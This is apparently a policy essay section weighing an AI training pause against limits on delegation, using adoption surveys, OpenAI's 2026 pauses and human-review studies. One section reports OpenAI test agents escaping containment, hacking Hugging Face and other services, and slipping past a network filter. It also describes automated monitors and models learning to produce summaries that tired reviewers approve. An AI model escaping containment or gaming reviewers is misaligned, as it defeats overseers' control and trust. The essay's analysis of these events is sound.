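The table's assumption that A stays at 50% makes a pause look more effective than it would be. Developers could raise A during a pause by building better software around existing models.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong AI models to write a "harness" for a weaker one. A harness is a program that controls how each question is presented to the weaker model, does some of the reasoning in ordinary code and checks the format of the answer. The strong model could try out its harness on 5% of the questions. The researchers then tested the harness on 3,900 questions about what the characters in a story believe or want. With the best harness, GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 without any change to the model itself.

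Most of the improvement came from moving fragile reasoning out of the model and into code, and on one of the four sets of questions the harness turned the whole task into fixed rules. Fixed rules work for puzzles that follow a pattern, but a bank's difficult borrowers don't follow one. The harnesses also helped a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash, less than they helped GPT-5.4-mini. So this is better evidence that cheap models can catch up on narrow tasks than that the best models would keep improving. That could still be enough for the bank, because much of its work follows a pattern, and a cheap model that does this work reliably is more attractive than an expensive one.

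*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposes a way to compare such gains with those from training, called the compute-equivalent gain. Researchers test a model with and without the improvement, then estimate how much computation it would have taken to train a model that did equally well without it. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs as well with a harness as one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ does without it, the gain is five. With that harness, a developer could keep its model at the limit permitted by the MIRI draft treaty and still offer customers the performance of a model trained with five times as much computation.

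*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger training runs and better algorithms together improve models each year as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation would. Improvements after pretraining, including tools, better prompts and harnesses, raise the total to more than thirtyfold. These later improvements contribute a factor of about three, or roughly a third of annual progress on a logarithmic scale. A pause would stop some of them, such as making synthetic data for further training.

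Suppose, generously, that all of this third continued during the pause, so that A rose by three points a year. D would then reach 62% after ten years instead of 45%. The pause would lose nearly half its effect and do no better than limits on use alone.

If the pause capped computation, better algorithms and cheaper inference would also raise A. A model may be able to assess a complicated business loan by making 500 attempts and comparing them, but a bank will use it this way only if that costs less than a loan officer. Robots could also bring existing AI into warehouses and kitchens. Much of what they need is data about handling objects, which developers can collect by putting robots to work. Developers also train robots in simulation, which takes a lot of computing, so a rule on chips would slow progress in robotics more than a rule that covered only the largest training runs.

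Ordinary use would help developers find these improvements. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides technological progress into invention, product development, adoption and the slower reorganisation of firms and laws around the product. Each step builds on the one before, but inventors and developers also need to learn from the people who use their products. In the model, A drives D, but in reality D would also raise A a little, because thousands of banks would discover where the current AI model fails and pay someone to write software that works around it.

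No one knows how much all this would add during a pause. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (September 2026) asked how much economic benefit the world would lose each year if frontier training stopped while people kept adapting the best existing models with a small amount of further training. He had not seen a great analysis of the question. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment needs much the same estimate, but would count some of those benefits as harms.

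### What people expect of the future

A pause might also change what people expect AI to do next, and so affect them before it affected any model. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in people's ability to do a task because they think AI will soon be able to do it. For example, a 19-year-old decides not to study credit analysis, and a bank stops taking on trainees. A few years later the bank is short of loan officers and buys a model to replace them, partly because people expected AI to do the job. This could happen even if the expected AI arrived late or worked badly.

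A long pause that people believed in would weaken this effect in its first year, when the table shows the pause doing least. A student needs several years to qualify and hopes to work for 40 more, so wouldn't choose a career because AI companies had stopped training for six months. The length also matters to the bank. If it expects a much better model next spring, it may put off reorganising its lending around the present one. If a pause rules that out, the bank may as well start now, and k goes up.

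Public opinion could also shift k in either direction. Voters might resist further delegation if they took a pause as proof that AI was dangerous, or become less wary if they thought the pause had dealt with the danger. There is no evidence yet on which is more likely, and countries could easily differ.

### Which losses could today's models already cause?

Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door and people then decide whether to walk through it. A training pause would prevent new models from creating further options of this kind. How much that would help differs between the economy, culture and the state, because existing AI has already made much more possible in some of these areas than in others.

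A training pause wouldn't remove today's models, which could already weaken the position of many office workers. These models can read, write, calculate and program, and a firm can copy them as often as it likes, whereas a new loan officer takes years to train. A pause also wouldn't change the legal incentive to use AI instead of people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an employer has to pay social contributions for a person and observe limits on working hours, but has few such obligations for AI.

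A training pause would do more for nurses, electricians and builders, whose work existing AI mostly can't do, than for office workers. As long as they were indispensable, they would keep their bargaining power and wages. A collapse in wages across the economy, like the one Kulveit and colleagues sketch, seems to need better AI and much better robots, so an early enough pause could prevent it. Office workers who lost their jobs might compete for manual ones and push down wages there, but this would be a milder problem than having no useful work to offer.

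Culture is more exposed, because an AI system can affect what people believe without replacing anyone or writing better than the best human. It only has to be cheap, patient and usually right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who follows an adviser with probability ε and otherwise acts as they would have without it. For example, someone might start asking an assistant for driving directions, stop checking them because they are nearly always right, and after a year be unable to find the route alone. ε has grown because the person got used to following the advice, though their goals haven't changed and the assistant needn't have improved. The model leaves out the many people who use AI advice to make a better plan of their own, for example by guessing that a detour means heavy traffic.

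*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how such habits could spread through competition. Before people compete with AI agents that work alone, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those people work faster but their assistants have shifted the work away from what they value, the work that succeeds will gradually reflect human values less. This could happen at a magazine that uses only current models and keeps all its writers.

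A pause would interrupt one cultural loop, in which text written by AI systems ends up in the data used to train later ones. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney, and users posted their conversations with it online. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. A pause would also give people time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural antibodies, the kind of wariness that societies slowly learned towards spam and online radicalisation. This would be easier with a fixed set of models than with one that changed every few months. Even so, a pause would probably do least for culture, because existing AI can write articles, choose who sees them and provide companionship.

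Governments fall somewhere in between. Existing models can draft laws, summarise public consultations and advise ministers. A minister who relies on them for what to propose, how to word it and what the law already says may have little influence left, even if models don't improve. If laws got longer because AI could write and read them, citizens would need AI to understand their own rights.

Armed force is different because an army still needs soldiers, even if machines pick its targets. A training pause could preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders for as long as it also kept robots from replacing them. But it might not preserve officers' control over targeting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI may decline in steps too small to notice until people have already given up their authority. Existing AI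 might be enough for officers to come to approve whatever targets a system suggested, as the bank's loan officers did with loans.

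## What do adoption figures and the pauses of 2026 show?

How much a training pause would achieve depends partly on how much people have already delegated to AI and how fast they are delegating more. The simple model of capability and delegation used invented numbers for both. Surveys count how many firms and workers use AI at all, which is easier to measure than delegation. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice in 2026, so it is possible to look at what its customers did during those pauses.

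### How many firms use AI?

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% said yes from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, with 19.8% in the round that ended on 3 May. The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. Large firms used AI more than small ones. Use had grown since December to 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, but had not changed significantly among those with fewer than 20. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey up to 9 August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest used AI, so the pattern had hardly changed.

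These figures are not directly comparable with older ones. Before November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about AI used "in any business function", so part of any jump between the two series comes from the new wording, as Princeton Info's *Census Bureau* also points out. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption, as measured by the old question, grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, though from a low base.

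Firms expect AI adoption to grow more slowly from here. In the 2026 rounds, between 20% and 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, only slightly more than were already using it. Such forecasts have been accurate before. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that at the start of 2025 around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with this.

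If use rose steadily from 17% to 20% between December and May, about a tenth of the remaining firms would take up AI each year at that rate. In the invented numbers, people closed a fifth of the adoption gap each year. The comparison is loose because it counts firms, not tasks, and a firm that already uses AI can hand over many more tasks without changing its answer. But it gives some reason to take the slower versions of the model seriously.

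The share of workers employed at firms that use AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a supplement to the Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026. It found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate was 50% to 60%. But 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about.

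Workers report more use than their employers do. Allen cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025, compared with the 32% who were employed at firms that reported using it. The surveys used different methods, so the difference may not be exact, but some people are probably using AI at work without their employer counting it. A loan officer at the regional bank might paste applications into a chatbot on her phone while the managers truthfully report that the bank has not adopted AI. A rule that applied only to the bank's official systems would not cover this use.

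### Are firms that delegate more pulling ahead?

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey between 4 May and 8 June. Of these, 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, more than four times the Census figure. The difference probably has a lot to do with who answered. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that the online survey drew responses from 97 nations and that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion. Of those who described using AI in their own jobs, more than 70% were senior managers or executives. The survey therefore mostly describes larger organisations as their senior staff see them.

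Tinkoff and colleagues asked separately about AI agents, which the basic Census question leaves out. They define agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Such systems are closer to what the regional bank's model did in later years than to what it did in the first. In large organisations, the share of respondents who reported using agents at scale somewhere in the organisation rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while in smaller ones it stayed at 22%.

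Even these figures overstate how much work agents do, because an organisation counts if it uses agents at scale in just one department. Across all respondents, 12% reported agents at scale in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A bank that let an agent run its whole lending business would still be unusual.

Krueger's "adopt or die" argument is that firms that hold back will lose out to firms that delegate to AI. The McKinsey survey is a rough check on this, and at first sight its results count against the argument. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of respondents whose organisations were scaling AI rose from 38% to 44%, but the share who thought AI had added anything to earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant.

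Profits are a poor measure of competitive pressure. Once the regional bank and its rival both answer within a minute, neither gains borrowers from the other, and their profits may be no higher than when both employed loan officers. Yet neither can go back on its own without losing customers. Flat earnings could therefore mean that delegation brings little advantage, or that every firm delegates to keep up with its rivals and customers get the benefit. Distinguishing the two would require evidence of what happened to firms that refused to delegate, which respondents' estimates of their own earnings don't provide.

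About 20% of respondents said the operating costs of AI had limited their use of it. If a training pause freed up chips and made inference cheaper, some of these organisations would probably delegate more to AI.

The survey's findings on jobs are weaker than its findings on use. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, about half that share reported a reduction, but 39% expected one in the coming year. Expected cuts have therefore far exceeded reported ones, which is how the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin.

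Headcounts at firms that adopt AI can also leave out job losses at other firms. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some piece of software because it could build the same thing with AI coding agents. The programmers who would have written that software work for another company, perhaps one that has not adopted agents itself, so a survey limited to AI job cuts at respondents' own workplaces would not count any jobs lost there.

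### Do any of these figures measure influence?

The bank's managers would have given the Census Bureau the same answer whether their model was summarising applications or approving loans. The share of firms that use AI can therefore stay flat while people lose a great deal of influence inside those firms, or rise quickly without anyone losing much if most new adopters use AI only to write advertisements.

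Counting functions or agents gives a better idea of how far delegation has gone, but doesn't show who can overrule the system. Job losses come closest to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by implicit alignment, since they show whether an employer still needs people. But they don't show who makes the decisions, because a bank could keep all its loan officers and give them nothing to decide, or dismiss half and leave the rest fully in charge.

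Half of the McKinsey respondents who use AI at work said that it helped them make better decisions, and 80% said that it made them more productive. For some people these answers probably do reflect a gain in influence, but an endoscopist who was losing the ability to spot growths without AI could truthfully have given both answers too.

Senior people also seem to notice fewer drawbacks. Tinkoff and colleagues asked about negative effects such as stress, mental fatigue and a reduced ability to think critically. 47% of middle managers and other employees reported at least one, compared with 31% of executives and senior managers. If that difference is real, the people who decide how far an organisation delegates have less first-hand experience of these effects than the people who work under their decisions.

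Surveys of firms reveal almost nothing about culture, where ChatGPT's user numbers give a better indication of scale. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in November, 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion people a week. Over nine in ten pay nothing, so their use barely shows up in subscription revenue either. Someone who asks a free chatbot whether to leave her husband may be giving up more judgement than a company that spends $1 million on automated invoices. The number of users doesn't show how many people ask such questions or how many simply do what the answer suggests.

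Governments are even harder to judge from this evidence. The Census survey covers businesses, and one industry breakdown in McKinsey's results includes just 71 public and social sector respondents worldwide whose organisations used AI. That is far too few to show how much ministries, courts or armies depend on AI. Even a large sample would have to record something other than use, such as how often officials reject a system's recommendations.

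### What did OpenAI stop?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also got into four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. By the definitions used here, this was a partial training pause, with an end condition for the largest run.

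OpenAI had also limited its internal use of AI, though only in research. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. A significant part of that work was still waiting in mid-August.

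On 20 September another agent, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached the live internet. There it asked another company's chatbot at least 20 questions. One was what the capital of France was, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026). OpenAI ended that training run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

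The announcement, on 25 September, did not make clear which models the pause covered or how long it would last. Read literally, it could have meant that customers lost access to tools too, but that seems not to have happened. When OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, it said that it had resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI counted the 11 days from the incident, but it stopped the other work only later, so that part of the pause may have lasted as little as six days.

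The restrictions on internal use are in some ways more interesting than the training pauses, because they show an organisation trying to do without AI it already had. Rodriguez says that, by OpenAI's own account, its agents do about three days of work for each day its human researchers work. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and one of its first steps was to restore code execution. This fits Krueger's worry that dependence makes existing AI hard to take away, but the support is weak because OpenAI did not separate the effects of losing the agents from those of stopping training, and it is unclear how much of the agents' work the restrictions covered.

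OpenAI also delegated more of its security work to AI as a result. Its new monitoring system uses automated detectors to look for dangerous behaviour and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system alerts staff if a serious violation seems likely, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule one out within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company used teams of AI agents during the September pause to try to break out of its research environments, and fixed the flaws they found. People still decide whether to stop, but they increasingly depend on AI to detect when they should, so a pause that reduces the risk of a sudden loss of control can slightly increase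 the risk of a gradual one.

### Did customers use less AI?

Both pauses fell almost entirely in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's sales grew strongly in that quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth to new models, large price cuts and agents that help customers automate work. The number of paying ChatGPT customers also rose slightly.

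These customers never went without new models, because a two-week pause ends long before a company runs out of trained models to release. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, between the two pauses. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, which cost half as much as two of its other models and was meant for high-volume tasks such as data entry and invoice processing. GPT-6.2 followed before the end of November.

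Sales then stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story, says that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own expectations. On 29 September, however, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had cited unnamed sources who put annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion. The lower figure is easier to believe, because $10 billion in a quarter is equivalent to $40 billion a year, and a growing company could plausibly have reached a rate of $50 billion by the quarter's end. The apparent drop between the two reports therefore probably never happened.

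The Journal's sources mostly blame the stall on GPT-6.2, which customers liked less than GPT-6. OpenAI's sales surged after a popular model and flattened after a disappointing one, which counts against the argument that a training pause would hardly affect adoption. If customers were still busy finding uses for the models they had, the quality of the next model should not have mattered much to sales.

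Part of the explanation may be that customers were choosing between companies. A bank that already uses AI for loans may switch to whichever model is best that month without changing how much work it delegates. During a pause that covered every company, there would be no new models to switch to, and sales would depend on how much more work customers wanted to give the old ones. Price cuts also make revenue harder to interpret, because if a company halves its price and its customers double their use, its revenue stays flat.

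Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Quarterly growth therefore fell from almost 150% to about 45%. Understanding AI considers the possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products is close to saturation. If so, the adoption gap may be narrow among programmers, who took up AI early, and they would need better models to delegate more. A training pause would then slow delegation in software much sooner than in lending or retail. But Anthropic may instead have lost customers to OpenAI's cheaper, improved products, and 45% growth in three months would be unusually fast for a saturated market.

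Anthropic's revenue growth during the pauses does not show what OpenAI would have earned if it had kept training. Both companies grew by a little under half in the third quarter, but they count revenue differently and released different products at different prices.

### The executives' view

Some people who sell or study AI are confident that a frontier slowdown would change little for users. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says most business customers don't use the most advanced models and would keep adopting AI without newer ones. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, thinks it makes economic sense for developers to advance only as fast as the market can absorb their work.

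These are opinions, and PYMNTS asked for them in September, before OpenAI's sales stalled. Mikhailov may well be right about most firms. But according to data from the payments company Ramp, cited in the same article, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers. That revenue could therefore depend on new models even if most firms are indifferent to them and are still trying out last year's, because a small number of heavy users spend more when a better model arrives.

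Influence may be concentrated in the same way. If those heavy users include the largest banks, insurers and employers, a pause that affected only them could still matter to millions of people who never choose an AI model themselves.

New AI capabilities can spread quickly among criminals, who don't need compliance approval or staff retraining. Ben Colman, who runs a deepfake-detection company, says fraudsters use each new capability against banks' contact centres about three to six months after its release. The banks then need faster defences, which may well mean more AI, so fraudsters' use of a new model could force even a bank that is slow to adopt AI to use more of it.

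### Why such short pauses settle so little

In the invented model, the share of all tasks that AI can do rises by ten percentage points each year. An 11-day pause at every company in the world would leave that share about 0.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Delegation would be about 0.05 points lower a year later. The Census figure moved between 17% and 20% in less than five months without any pause to explain it, so no survey of this kind could detect such a small effect. OpenAI's pauses would have had an even smaller effect, since other companies could continue.

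Results from only the first quarter after a longer pause could also be misleading. Freed chips might have raised delegation by then, even if the pause would reduce it over ten years. OpenAI's third-quarter results cannot show even the early effect, because the company was launching GPT-6 and cutting prices at the same time. Monitoring also used some of its computing capacity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computation as the model itself uses, so not all the chips freed by a safety pause will go to customers.

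Anthropic's delay to pretraining is longer, but any gap in its products would appear months later, and by then a rival may have filled it. We therefore can't tell from Anthropic's December sales what effect the delay had. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Even many more such pauses would add little evidence on gradual disempowerment if each ended before customers noticed that a model was missing.

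A pause would be more informative if it covered all the leading developers, outlasted their stock of unreleased models, and began after researchers had recorded which decisions people were still making. Researchers could then see what a regional bank, for example, did in a year without any new model. It might let its current model approve larger loans alone because staff had come to trust it, or it might keep the existing limit and wait for a new model.

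## Could limits on delegation and deployment do the work instead?

A banking regulator could forbid a regional bank from letting any AI model approve loans alone, whatever AI companies were training, and without waiting to see what the bank does with its current model. Kulveit and colleagues include rules like this among four groups of remedies for gradual disempowerment, none of which is a halt on training.

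"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes four kinds of response. The first is to measure how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and whether laws are becoming too complex for citizens to follow. The second is to prevent AI from gaining too much influence by requiring human oversight, limiting what AI may own, and taxing the revenue it generates. The third is to strengthen people's own influence with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. More direct democracy might not be enough, because a state that followed public opinion more closely would also be more exposed to AI's effects on culture. The fourth is research on "ecosystem alignment", meaning ways to keep a whole civilisation of people, institutions and AI systems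 serving human values. The paper acknowledges that nobody has a compelling picture of what that would look like.

Governments could adopt limits on AI's influence sooner than other measures, but Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. They often require giving up something valuable, and the more they require, the more a firm gains by breaking them or by complying on paper while still delegating to AI. Countries that adopt limits may also fall behind those that don't, eventually leaving the most powerful economies in the countries where people have the least say.

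The paper doesn't estimate how long a stopgap might last. Limits on use might give people time to find something better if they held for 20 years, but they would be nearly useless if firms evaded them after one. In the simple model of delegation, which uses invented numbers, these limits did more than a training pause for the first few years.

### Requiring a person to decide

If a bank may not lend without a loan officer's decision, the borrower can appeal to a person and the officer keeps some bargaining power. California has passed a similar law for discipline and dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily",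 a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. Employers may not use a result that the reviewer can't corroborate.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer checks the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding. The reviewer therefore has to do more than sign off. But an employer could try to avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one factor among several, and the law doesn't define "primarily relies".

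Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, calling its restrictions "overly broad" and objecting to making businesses notify workers about even innocuous tools (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). The vetoed bill also covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). The sponsor got a law in 2026 only after dropping these parts.

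SB 947 stops employers from letting a machine judge workers on its own, but not from replacing workers with one. The regional bank's managers could decide among themselves to dismiss every loan officer because a model now did the work. Another California law, SB 951, would at least make the dismissals visible. From January 2027, when automation causes a mass layoff, the employer's notice must state how many people will lose their jobs, which tasks are being automated and with what type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. This is close to the measurement that Kulveit and colleagues want, but it doesn't prevent the layoffs.

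The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decisions. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act requires that people who supervise high-risk systems be able to notice anomalies, guard against relying on the system too much, interpret its output and override it. High-risk uses include medical diagnosis and assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies, so a European version of the regional bank could let a model decide many of its business loans.

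Most of these duties were to start in August 2026. In July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The delay is roughly what one would expect from the stopgap argument. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes governments loosening AI rules in the name of innovation and competitiveness, while companies warn that the cost of compliance will drive development elsewhere. Still, the EU did not repeal the duties.

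### Do reviewers catch errors or just approve?

A required human decision protects very little if the person approves everything. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, first without AI. They then saw an AI system's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

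When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that reviewers are least reliable when a model's mistake appears to have support.

Chanda and colleagues' counts also imply that the AI alone was right about 87.5% of the time, more often than the physicians were when using it. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the randomised medical trials that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, AI sometimes helped doctors do better, but doctors with AI did not reliably beat AI alone.

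Reviewers do better when they have something definite to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites passages in court documents, using people who review debt lawsuits that the debtor has not answered. Reviewers who used it were 6% more accurate, spent over 25% less time on each requirement they checked, and made 47% fewer errors about the date of the last payment. A loan officer who has to judge whether a new bakery will survive can't look up the answer the way these reviewers could check a date against the documents.

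People can also ignore a machine's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-scoring tool and then drifted back to their earlier habits. It also warns that review turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases. A loan officer with 20 applications in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each, but with 200 she has less than two and a half. A law that requires a human decision but sets no maximum caseload would let a bank cut its loan officers from ten to one.

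*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study knew they were being studied and answered only 16 questions. Reviewers who check thousands of real cases over several years might be more careful, because patients depend on them, or less careful, because they are tired and the AI has been right hundreds of times in a row.

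These studies mostly measure accuracy, but people worried about gradual disempowerment also want humans to be able to say no. The two aims can conflict. If the AI alone is right in 87.5% of cases and a physician using AI in 82.6%, requiring the physician to decide adds about five errors per hundred cases. A supporter of human control might accept that for decisions about small business loans but not about cancer. Kulveit and colleagues say that limits sacrifice value, and these extra errors are part of that loss. The number of extra errors will probably grow as models improve.

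### Strategic friction

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks much of the problem lies in software built to run as smoothly as possible. She told CBS News that "strategic friction" can be good because it draws people's attention to critical issues they might otherwise overlook. In practice, this means stopping an AI system at steps chosen in advance so that a person has to think.

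Mitchell and colleagues list many ways of doing this. At the bank, a loan officer could record her own decision before seeing the model's. The software could ask her what evidence would change her mind. Managers could plant known errors among the applications and give her a break or more training if she missed them. She could also regularly assess some loans without AI, so that she doesn't lose her skill as the endoscopists did in the study described earlier. If enough officers did this, the bank could still take lending back from the model.

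Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI weakens the abilities it requires. People who approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work and train the next model on them, the model may learn to write confident summaries that a tired person will accept. A training pause would interrupt this loop but would not reduce reviewers' fatigue.

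One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan that the user is expected to authorise. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act fast and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow.

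Firms could easily weaken friction, because it takes time and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Some versions, such as recording how long each officer spends on an application, are also workplace surveillance. And friction may not be enough even when people accept it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, all the physicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, as Mitchell would advise, yet most still abandoned a right answer when a wrong one seemed to have a source.

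### Reserving some areas for people

A government can also keep AI out of particular decisions. California's AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that Newsom also signed a ban on lawyers handing core work entirely to AI. Under such rules, hospitals and law firms still need professionals, who can object, resign or go on strike.

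Both laws still let AI advise, so a doctor who has stopped questioning the advice may comply with AB 1979 even though the model effectively makes the decisions. Bans on a type of product are easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to find the product. From January 2027, California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools that infer a worker's emotional state. But it exempts tools that ensure workplace safety, so a vendor could try to sell the same software as a way to spot tired drivers.

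In culture, the risk may come from the service itself. Shortly before China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. A training pause would have left those agents running. However, users who want a companion can still ask a general-purpose assistant to play one. A state that decides which AI companions people may talk to also gains influence over what they think, which Kulveit and colleagues warn could weaken democratic accountability.

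Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, would give this power to citizens instead of officials. Assemblies chosen partly by lot would set binding standards, and a company with a new type of cultural AI, such as a companion or a tutor, would have to show that it was safe before release. Sahoo wants the checks done before release because people whose tastes and values AI has changed may not feel they have lost anything. He also proposes an index of how much of culture people still make, select and take part in. A sharp fall would trigger a review. No country has such an index, and it would be hard to agree on how to weigh a song against a conversation with a chatbot.

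### Limits on ownership and taxes on use

Governments could forbid AI systems to own assets or trade on their own account. This would guard against the future Millidge fears, in which independent AI agents capture part of every round of growth. The obvious way around the ban is for a person or company to own the assets on paper and do whatever the AI recommends. The ban would also change nothing at the regional bank, where people own the shares and the bank owns the loans. But hardly any AI systems own anything yet, so a ban would disrupt little now. By the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, that makes the ban less tempting to evade, at least until such agents become profitable.

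A tax would make AI more expensive without forbidding any use of it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose taxing tokens, the small units of text that language models read and write. Providers already bill many customers by the token. Under a 10% tax, a provider that billed a customer $1 would owe ten cents to the government of the customer's country. The provider couldn't escape the tax by moving its data centres, and countries without their own AI companies would receive revenue.

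The tax would help public budgets more than loan officers. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment, so the bank would pay nothing extra. Even without the exemption, the effect could be tiny. If a model assesses an application for $1 and an officer costs $100, a 10% tax raises the model's price to only $1.10. Kulveit and colleagues would use part of the revenue from AI taxes to subsidize human participation in key sectors. That would help the officer more directly, but in this example the subsidy would have to be almost $99 per application to match the model's price.

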